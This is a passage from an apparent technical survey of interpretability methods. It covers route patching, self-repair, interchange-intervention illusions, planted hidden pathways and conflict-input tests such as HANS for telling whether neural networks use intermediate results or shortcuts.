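G(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1( f0(x3) + x2 ) + f0(x1) + x0

When all four inputs are the same, this is the original network. Suppose f0 computes the simple result. Changing only x3 shows whether f1 uses that result, and changing only x1 shows whether the result goes directly to the output.

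Blocking individual routes distinguishes two arrangements that, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, look identical when researchers patch whole components. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens A's effect.

Route patching can also show that an appealing explanation is incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard explanation of how a two-layer language model continues a phrase it has already seen in the text. They kept the routes named in the explanation and scrambled the other routes into the two attention heads responsible. The explanation scored 28% on a scale where 0% is as bad as scrambling all of those heads' input and 100% matches the original network on every example. Adding some routes it had left out raised the score to 49%.

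Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. In a helper they often won't, because the effect of the simple result depends on the rest of the computation. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure such dependence between one component and everything that bypasses it:

interaction = Y(all original) − Y(only the component original) − Y(all but the component original) + Y(all altered)

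Let Y be 1 if a model gives the same answer as on the original input, and 0 otherwise. In the toy case, suppose the original input has (p, k) = (1, 1), the altered input has (0, 0), and the component is the final parity. H gives its original answer only if both p and k are original, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. S gives its original answer whenever the parity is original, so its interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. Two components that can each produce the answer alone have an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

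This is almost a direct measure of whether y = g(h, r) or y = f(h), but it depends on the choice of Y. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero whenever the two effects on Y add. For example, if p and k each added a point to the score of every answer that matched them, and Y were that score, the interaction would be zero in H too.

### The base-digit study

The most thorough use of these methods on an explicit list of candidate helpers is by Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained transformers from scratch to find a single digit of a number in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the answer is

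y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, both digits of 255 in base 16 are 15, so the answer is 15 for D = 0 and D = 1, and 0 for D = 2. The formula suggests working in stages: compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder on division by B. If the network does this, the power and the quotient are helpers.

Three ten-layer networks, trained from different random starting points on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in the training data. Linear probes found all the expected quantities. Their scores are R² values, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. At the position of D in the input, the probes scored 1.00 for B^D and 0.96 for the quotient, both before and after rounding. Predicting the same quantities directly from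 N, B and D gave only 0.25 and 0.50. Late in the network, probes decoded the final answer at the output positions with a score of 0.94. These results fit the staged method. One warning sign was that probes also did well on the networks before any training, sometimes nearly as well as afterwards.

Darade and Thorat then blocked the attention from the output positions to the position of D, one layer after another.

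| Layers in which the route is blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% |
| All (0 to 9) | 32.06% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |

The networks depended mainly on what this route carried in the early layers. The probes for the quotient worked best at layer 2 but already worked well in earlier layers, so the timing alone does not show what the output positions were receiving.

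To find out whether the route carries D itself or the finished quotient, the researchers swapped its contents. They took what the output positions read from D's position in a donor prompt and inserted it into a run on the original prompt, leaving everything else at D's position unchanged. The test needs a donor with a different N, because if the donor differs only in D, the network should switch to the donor's answer in either case. For example, if N is 255 in the original and 100 in the donor, with B = 16 and D = 1 in both, the quotients, rounded down, are 15 and 6. The answer should change from 15 to 6 if the route carries the quotient, and stay at 15 if it carries only D.

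| Donor differs in | Original prompt's answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

A swap in layer 1 alone, with donors that differed in D, produced the donor's answer 67.63% of the time and the original answer 25.11% of the time. Information about D therefore travels mostly, but not entirely, through that layer. A probe can read a quotient almost perfectly at the position of D, but the output positions do not use it.

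The quotient might still have reached the output from somewhere else. To check, the researchers searched backwards from the output for a small set of attention routes that could preserve most of the network's accuracy. With only the routes they kept, about 28% of the possible connections between positions, the network reached 93.40% accuracy. In this reduced network, N, B and D reached the output positions along mostly separate routes. Of the 18 connections found across the three networks, 17 occurred in all three.

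The study rules out only that the quotient helps along one route, from the position of D to the output. Darade and Thorat did not fully analyze the computation at the output positions, where the three quantities meet, and the networks may well divide and round there. The reduced network is sufficient for most answers, but it is missing about six points of accuracy, and the search does not rule out other sufficient sets of routes. The results also give no evidence of a shortcut, since the networks are right on nearly all new combinations and their answers depend on all three inputs. The quotient at D's position appears to be unused, like the sum in the three-number network described earlier.

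### The counting study

In the base-digit networks, a decodable value had no effect on the answer. In the image transformer that Huang and Chang trained to count black shapes, some patches affected the answer even though a probe could not read the count well from them.

The model has tokens for image patches and one summary token. In the early layers, copying an extra shape's activity into an empty patch raised the count from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, the researchers copied the activity of a shape that was in both pictures. This added no shape, but the answer still changed to the other picture's count.

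In the patches that contained a shape, copying affected the answer at earlier layers than those where the count was easy to decode. The order was reversed for the summary token. A probe recovered the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still adding information to the summary token after the middle layers, so the inserted value was not yet final. If so, the lack of an effect in the middle layers shows only that the value at that depth did not fix the answer, and it is weak evidence about whether the count normally passes through this token.

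The values that did affect the answer were also incomplete. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's activity from a picture of three shapes into a picture of the rectangle alone, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. The middle-layer patches seem to hold a partial result that later layers combine with others. This would mean they feed the full solution rather than replace it, but the researchers call their explanation preliminary and did not test it by blocking the individual routes.

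### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, later components sometimes make up for much of the loss. This is called self-repair, and it can make an important component look unimportant.

The best-known example is GPT-2 small completing a sentence with the right name. *Interpretability in the Wild* found three attention heads that copy the name to the output, and eight backup heads whose role became clear only after the researchers removed the first three. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the right name's lead in score over the wrong name. Removing the three main heads reduced the lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their normal output, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

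McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model that was completing factual statements. After they removed an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's score. Part of this came from another attention layer, which contributed more than before. The rest came from MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading answer and now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of the network at random during training and that researchers had suspected of causing self-repair.

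Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right answer's score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers had some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution. One cause is rescaling, which doesn't involve backups. The network rescales its activity before producing an answer, and removing a component usually shrinks the total activity, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. By a rough estimate, this offset about 30% of a head's direct effect.

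Researchers disagree about whether the components that compensate for a removal switch on afterward or were active all along. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many compensating components were constantly counteracting the removed one, and that removing it only ends this opposition. If one component adds 1 point to an answer's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first has a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of +0.7. The score falls by only 0.3, even though nothing switched on.

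A single removal cannot separate these explanations, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal gradually. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict, and moved these neurons' values in steps from normal to the value for the opposite verdict. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, but 68 of 81 later components responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation, perhaps because reversing a signal, unlike deleting it, need not shrink the total. This is good evidence for constant opposition, but only on one task with a one-word answer. The backup heads in GPT-2 may be a mixture. They had a combined contribution of 0.57 before any removal, so they were not all dormant, and Vaidyanathan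 and colleagues found that some of them had about the same effect with or without the main heads.

Compensation depends on more than the size of a disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing blocks from an image model with making equally large changes unrelated to what the blocks computed, and found that the compensation depended on the content of the block.

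A null result can mislead an investigator who is trying to tell helpers from shortcuts. Suppose H had a second copy of k that took over when the investigator ablated the first. Holding the first copy at 0 would then leave H's accuracy unchanged, just as in S. Testing on balanced inputs helps, because a model that gets them right must compute k somewhere, so a null result there means that the investigator has missed a copy. On skewed inputs, it could equally mean that the model has no k. Removing a suspected shortcut raises the same problem. If the full computation can take over, accuracy stays the same even when the shortcut had been producing most of the answers.

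Researchers can look for missed copies in several ways. One is to restore a component as well as remove it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing one of the main name-copying heads from a normal run lowered the right name's lead by only 0.294, but restoring it in a run on an altered sentence raised the lead by 2.575. Another way, used by Gong and colleagues, is to remove a known component first and then measure how much more damage removing each remaining one does. On the eight backups in GPT-2 small, this method had a 94% chance of ranking a true backup above another head, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact network and 50% for random guessing. On other mechanisms, its ranking agreed only weakly with a separate measure of repair, with an average correlation of 0.12. The researcher also has to know which component to remove first.

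### Scores for partial dependence

A network may depend on an intermediate result only partly, and some researchers have tried to put a number on this. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, apply the idea to chain-of-thought, the reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. At each layer, they replace the activity at the positions of the written steps with activity from a run without them. They call the resulting fall in the answer's log-probability d_steps. They then do the same at an equal number of random other positions to get d_control, and count any rise as zero. The mediation score is

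mediation = max(0, d_steps − d_control) / (d_steps + d_control)

and the bypass score is 1 − mediation. They set mediation to 0 when both falls are tiny, and put a lower limit on the denominator. If the falls are 0.6 and 0.2, for example, mediation and bypass are both 0.5. Falls of 0.06 and 0.02 would give the same scores if they were above those limits, so the scores measure how specific the effect is to the written steps more than how large it is.

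On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the average mediation across layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained to reason, and 0.0065 for the much larger Phi-4. Many models showed clear mediation in a few layers and almost none in the rest. A high bypass score at one layer does not show that the model ignored its written reasoning, because attention may already have copied the relevant information to other positions. Even if the model did ignore that reasoning, it could have reached its answer through a full computation that never appears in the text.

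## When an intervention succeeds by a route the model does not normally use

An interchange intervention inserts a value that the network produced on another input and leaves the rest of the activity alone. The network may never produce that combination by itself, and the combination can activate a hidden pathway that stays inactive on natural inputs. If this pathway happens to give the answer that the helper account predicts, the intervention succeeds, and the value looks like a helper even though the network does not normally use it.

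Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that an intervention can easily push activity outside its natural range. Suppose the activity of two neurons, plotted on a plane, fills a disc of radius r centred at (0, 0). One input lies at the disc's right edge, (r, 0), and another at the top, (0, r). Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second input gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough pairs of inputs, this happens for almost every shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes. Grant and colleagues also measured this divergence in trained models under several common interventions, including distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions to swap.

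### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a small example of a swap that succeeds for the wrong reason. A network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

Only h3 carries x to the output. The output does not depend on h1, which is also a copy of x. It would change if h2 changed, but h2 is always 0.

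Let the base be 1 and the source 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h3 changes the output to 5, and swapping h1 leaves it at 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 sets h1 + h2 to the source's value, 5, and keeps h1 − h2 at the base's value, 1. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, even though h3, which normally determines the output, is still 1. The same swap works for every base and source, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

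The same thing could happen with the shuffled objects. A network might compute the final order by some other method and store the parity without using it. A search might then pair the stored parity with an inactive unit that can flip the parity of the answer. Swapping along the combined direction would change BCA to BAC, as in model H, where parity is a helper. Choosing bases on which the helper and shortcut accounts conflict would not reveal that this network does not normally use the stored parity.

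MLP layers allow many such pairings. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers back to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal that tells GPT-2 whether the repeated name in a sentence came first or second. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to matter little for this task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They measured the percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name that each swap removed, so a value above 100% means the wrong name came out ahead on average.

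| What the researchers swapped | MLP | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that the next components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the main activity, the three swaps had similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared without the ignored part, and swapping everything slightly strengthened the right answer. We would expect this pattern if the MLP direction worked through a normally inactive route.

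### How much the illusion matters

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object that the test in the table's second row can also reject a correct direction. In the three-unit network, swapping along the direction of h3 with its ignored part removed moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

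The same arithmetic gives 40% for the illusory direction, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order. These figures hold only if the shortened direction is not rescaled. Rescaling it to unit length, as in an ordinary swap, gives an output of 5 in both cases, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the two directions correctly in a network this small. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their example are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the directions' roles. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the activity of separate components.

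The GPT-2 result is also weaker than the 46.7% drop in the correct answer's lead suggests, because the MLP swap changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases. The model normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, and their own search in the residual stream reached an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component is important if swapping it removes half the lead, even if that swap alone can't change the answer.

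Makelov and colleagues also made a larger GPT-2 complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only mean "give the source's answer", and recommend training on many pairs and testing on others. Makelov and colleagues had already done this in their experiment with names, where they tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

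The exchange did not settle how often the problem occurs, because nobody knew for certain which route a successful swap in a trained model had used.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

An intervention can produce unnatural activity without making the result misleading. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless if later layers compute the same thing with or without it. For a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 is harmless, since W(h + v) = Wh. If later layers use only the sign of a value, a swap that preserves the sign changes nothing downstream, even if it combines the value with others in a way that never occurs naturally.

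Divergence is harmful (Grant and colleagues say "pernicious") if it activates a hidden pathway on which the investigator's claim depends. They construct a small network in which class A inputs produce the activity (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). One of the three units in the next layer computes

max(0, a + b − c − d)

from the four numbers a, b, c and d. This is 0 for all four natural inputs. The investigator now adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B input. Both answers change to A. For the second input, the change comes through a unit that class A also uses. For the first, the activity becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit above rises to 0.5, and the other two units stay at 0. The model's answer depends entirely on a unit that no natural input activates.

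A swap can also have side effects that the test inputs don't reveal. In an extended version of this network, the altered input still gets the answer A when a separate context value is below 0.75, but gets a third answer, C, when that value is above 0.75. Normally the context value has to exceed 1 to produce C.

Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway may not matter if the claim is only that a direction can control the answer, but it matters if the claim is that parity is a helper, because a helper has to contribute to the answer in normal runs.

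Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS to keep swapped activity close to natural activity with the same variable values. On the price-range task, small penalties reduced divergence without lowering IIA. But the penalty does not distinguish harmful divergence from harmless, and they acknowledge that they have no general way to do so.

### The planted-pathway study

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the question testable by planting hidden pathways in trained language models. They used GPT-2 small, two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject ("The keys near the cabinet are") and choosing "he" or "she" ("The king from Paris said that").

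Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on every prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes x far enough along u switches it on. Each altered model had 24 such units. Half of them responded to directions along which natural activity varies a lot, and some of these pushed towards the answer that their direction was already associated with. The other half responded to directions along which natural activity hardly varies.

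There were four kinds of pathways. "Silent" pathways were new units that wrote directly to the output, "hijack" pathways drove one existing neuron, and "distributed" pathways drove 64. All three pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. "In-range" pathways drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unnatural.

Liu and Chen made 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including full swaps, added average differences and several versions of DAS. They could also compute each intervention's effect with the planted pathways switched off. An intervention was a false success if it gave the predicted answer with those pathways on but not with them off.

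They then tested whether various measures could identify the false successes without this information. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random false success above a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The distance between altered and natural activity at the point of the intervention was a poor guide to whether a success was genuine. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural example and a related local measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. False successes were often closer to natural activity than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can change the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

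Their alternative looks downstream. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, it records the range of values in natural runs that gave the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the intervention with each of those neurons clamped to its range, and measures how much of the decision disappears:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD|

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. LD is the score of one answer minus the score of the other after the intervention, and LD_clamped is the same difference with clamping. The denominator is the typical size of this difference in natural runs. For example, if LD is 3, LD_clamped is 0.5 and the typical difference is 4, HPC is (3 − 0.5)/4, or about 0.63. An unnatural change that has no effect on later layers gives an HPC of 0.

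Clamping had an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model for the three kinds of pathway that show up in individual neurons. Liu and Chen treat these cases as a sanity check, because clamping comes close to switching the planted units off. The real test is the in-range pathways, for which they also tried a variant that first moves the activity in each later layer towards a local set of natural examples. This can correct unnatural combinations.

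| In-range pathways | Nearest-example distance | Clamping | Clamping after moving towards natural examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
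| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The variant helps on the larger models, but it is no better than guessing for pronouns in Qwen. So an investigator who doesn't know what kind of pathway to expect can't rely on either version to show that an intervention worked by the model's normal route.

DAS made the problem worse because it searches for any direction that produces the desired answer. Liu and Chen trained it on models with the three more visible kinds of pathway. On the pronoun task, the planted units supplied more than half of the decision in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On the verb task, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but reached 76% in Qwen. A high IIA can therefore come mostly from a route that the model never uses.

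In tests on GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural downstream activity to distributed alignment search (DAS) cut the share of pronoun successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS could not use the directions that carried the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes went through planted pathways, even with the penalty.

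### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied clamping to the original models to measure how often the problem shown with the planted pathways occurs there. They counted successful interventions with an HPC above 1, which means that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For standard interventions, the rate was at most 0.8% in every model and task.

They also ran DAS after excluding its best direction and the main directions of variation in the activity, which should make DAS more likely to use hidden pathways. When they excluded only one main direction, DAS succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes had an HPC above 1. The most likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

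In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on verbs and 10 of 71 on pronouns had an HPC above 1 with one main direction excluded. Excluding four directions gave similar rates. All these cases occurred at the final token and involved normally active neurons that the intervention had driven outside their range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism. Later layers may also compensate for the clamping (self-repair), which would distort the estimate.

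The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that push individual neurons out of their normal range. In the altered models, an HPC above 1 identified 80% to 94% of the false successes that used such pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used pathways within the normal range. Clamping also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention. A swap that works only along an unusual direction is therefore weak evidence that a sub-computation feeds the full solution, especially if swapping all the activity at the same point has no effect.

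### Matching any network to any algorithm

A separate problem arises when the map between activity and variables is too flexible. DAS learns rotations, which are linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allows any reversible map and proves that, under five assumptions, some such map will match any given network to any given algorithm. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input. Every possible answer must be reachable from some activity in each layer. The network needs enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables. Finally, both the network and the algorithm must solve the task.

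If the activity identifies the input, a map can in effect look up the input, compute the algorithm's variables and, after a swap, produce activity that leads to the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the investigator attributes to the network. A network that solves a task in one step would therefore match an algorithm that uses parity to reach its answer just as well as one that doesn't.

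The assumption that the network solves the task mattered little in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the right name, which only the two largest learned to do. With a non-linear map, even randomly initialised models of every size reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave near-perfect IIA from the start of training. With linear maps, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

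One reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences, so the restriction could miss some real helpers. It can also find false ones, because the subspace illusion needs only a linear map. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the hypothesised variable. For example, a more flexible type of linear map could make a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

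Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear map on names it had not been trained on, its IIA fell to a low level. The map had generalised well to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary random split would have missed the problem. Changing the prompts also exposed the random network in the price-range study.

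The investigator should also be able to locate each of the algorithm's variables in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where they are. It also requires that each variable in the algorithm be assigned a separate block of the network's variables. Without some such condition, an investigator can't check whether a claimed helper and the rest of the computation meet downstream.

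### What statistical guarantees add

All these scores come from a sample of swaps. On the skewed inputs, the output of Model S, the shortcut in the toy case, differs from the helper account's prediction on only 1% of swaps. An investigator who tried 100 random swaps would have a 37% chance of seeing no difference.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers first state which inputs and interventions a score covers, and then report an interval around it. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, the true score lies within

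√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, that is about 4.3 percentage points. This interval is not valid if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, so Asiaee also gives wider intervals that allow for repeated checking. A further version becomes narrower when the scores vary little, and reduced the number of swaps needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in his experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, provided they reweight the results to match the original mix. If they try many layers or directions and report the best, they need a stricter confidence level for each.

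Stating the mix of interventions matters as much as stating the interval. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

Asiaee states that the method estimates a score reliably but cannot show that the score measures the right thing. More swaps on the skewed inputs would only narrow the interval around S's 99% agreement with the helper account. The illusory direction in the three-unit network would score even higher, because it gives the predicted answer on every swap.

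## Testing on inputs where the two accounts disagree

If both accounts predict the same answers, more swaps cannot separate a helper from a shortcut. The simplest remedy is to find conflict inputs, on which the accounts predict different answers, and run the unaltered network on them. This needs no access to the network's internals, so an outsider can do it with a model that a company offers only as a service. But conflict inputs are usually off-distribution, and a network may do something on them that it never does on inputs like its training data (in-distribution inputs).

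### Building the inputs

The investigator starts by writing down the suspected shortcut as a rule that gives a definite answer s(x) for every input x it covers. If y*(x) is the intended solution's answer, the conflict inputs are those where s(x) and y*(x) differ. In the toy case of three shuffled objects, they are the shuffles with k = 1 or k = 2. The investigator then measures two things on them:

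accuracy = share of conflict inputs on which the model answers y*(x)

shortcut rate = share of conflict inputs on which the model answers s(x)

Suppose a model gets 10% of the conflict inputs right. If it gives the shortcut's answer to the other 90%, it is following the suspected rule, but if its errors are scattered over many other answers, something else has gone wrong. When a task has only two possible answers, every error is the shortcut's answer, so counting how often the model gives that answer adds nothing to its accuracy score. It is then useful to compare accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy near 50% could mean that the model is guessing, but accuracy near zero needs a systematic cause.

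The classic example is HANS, a test set for judging whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built it to test whether models rely on three crude rules (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019).

| Suspected rule | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| A sentence implies anything built from its own words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
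| A sentence implies any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

There was good reason to suspect them, because the first rule was right on 89% of the pairs it covered in MNLI, the standard training set (2,158 pairs fitted the rule and 261 contradicted it).

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs so that a model could not find the answer by comparing how plausible the sentences were. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in every construction the test required. The two halves of the test therefore differ mainly in whether the rule gives the right answer.

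All four models tested, including BERT, were almost always right where the rules were right. Where the rules were wrong, the models were usually right less than 10% of the time. An average over both halves would have been about 50%, the same as guessing. A difference in difficulty does not explain the gap, at least by human standards, since crowd workers scored 75% on pairs where the first sentence implied the second, which the rules got right, and 77% on the others.

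McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples built from the same templates. The models did very well, except for one that ignored word order and so could not solve some of the cases. This shows that the other three could handle such sentences, but the original training had not led them to do so.

The first rule covers every pair that the other two cover, yet it applies to only about 0.6% of the 392,702 training examples. The rules as written don't apply to the rest, so they cannot explain BERT's 84% accuracy on ordinary pairs. A looser tendency to answer "yes" when many words match could affect more of those pairs, but HANS does not measure that.

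Templates are useful when someone already suspects a particular cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose candidate cues from existing data. For example, the odds that an MNLI pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times higher if it contains the word "never". This does not show that a trained model uses the word. To test that, they take pairs that contain the cue but have a different label, measure how often the model gives the label that usually goes with the cue, and compare this with the rate on pairs without the cue. If a model answers "contradiction" on 12% of the non-contradiction pairs with "never" and 11% of the pairs without it, the word has little effect on its answers.

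Pairs with and without "never" may differ in other ways too, so the next step is to compare each pair that contains a cue with a version that lacks it. One language model rewrites the pair to remove the cue without changing the right answer, a program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. Of ten cues, nine affected BERT's answers and six affected those of RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same task. BERT used some cues for contradiction that RoBERTa did not. On a sentiment task, none of the candidate cues passed this test.

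This is better evidence than a correlation, but when a pair contains several cues, the rewriting usually removes them together, so some of the effect may come from another cue. The test also measures a change in the probability of an answer, so a cue would pass whether it replaces the full computation or only adds a vote to it, as in Model V.

### Planted signals in reasoning traces

Researchers who train their own networks can put a shortcut into the data and know exactly which inputs conflict with it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with nested arithmetic expressions, evaluated modulo 10 (keeping only the last digit). For add(square(double(2)), 1), the steps give 4, then 6, then 7. The network writes out these steps before its answer.

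Two trained networks share the same six-layer design. One reads the whole trace so far at every step. The other, a recursive model, opens a fresh context for each subproblem and passes back only the result, so it has no access to the inner steps of a subproblem it has finished.

Both networks were trained on traces of up to 595 tokens and were nearly perfect on new expressions within that limit. The first problem appeared on longer traces, where the full-trace network's score fell to 79.0% at up to 1.25 times the limit and to 24.5% at 1.25 to 1.5 times the limit. The recursive network stayed above 99% in both ranges.

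As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, these errors do not show what the full-trace network had learned. That network uses a separate learned vector for each input position, and training on short traces leaves the vectors for later positions untrained. Even the recursive network's score fell to 76.4% on traces more than five times the limit, though it rose to 85.0% when the researchers kept only the expressions in which no context was longer than those in training. Part of the drop therefore came from input length.

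The planted signals are more informative. In one construction, an inner expression returns a value z, and the whole expression is

add(square(square(Z)), Y), with Y = (z − z⁴) mod 10

where Z is the inner expression. The answer is z⁴ + z − z⁴, which is just z. If z is 3, for example, squaring twice gives 81, or 1 modulo 10, Y is 2, and the answer is 3. A network that sees the whole trace can copy z and skip the addition. For the conflict inputs, the researchers drew Y afresh. If Y is now 6, the right answer is 7, but the shortcut still gives 3.

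They made six such constructions and tested each on 300 conflict expressions.

| Planted signal | Full-trace accuracy | Full-trace shortcut rate | Recursive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value returned by an inner expression | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Number used inside an inner step | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three inner results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three inner results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
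| Sum of the positions where an inner result is 0 | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer falls on an even or odd position | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

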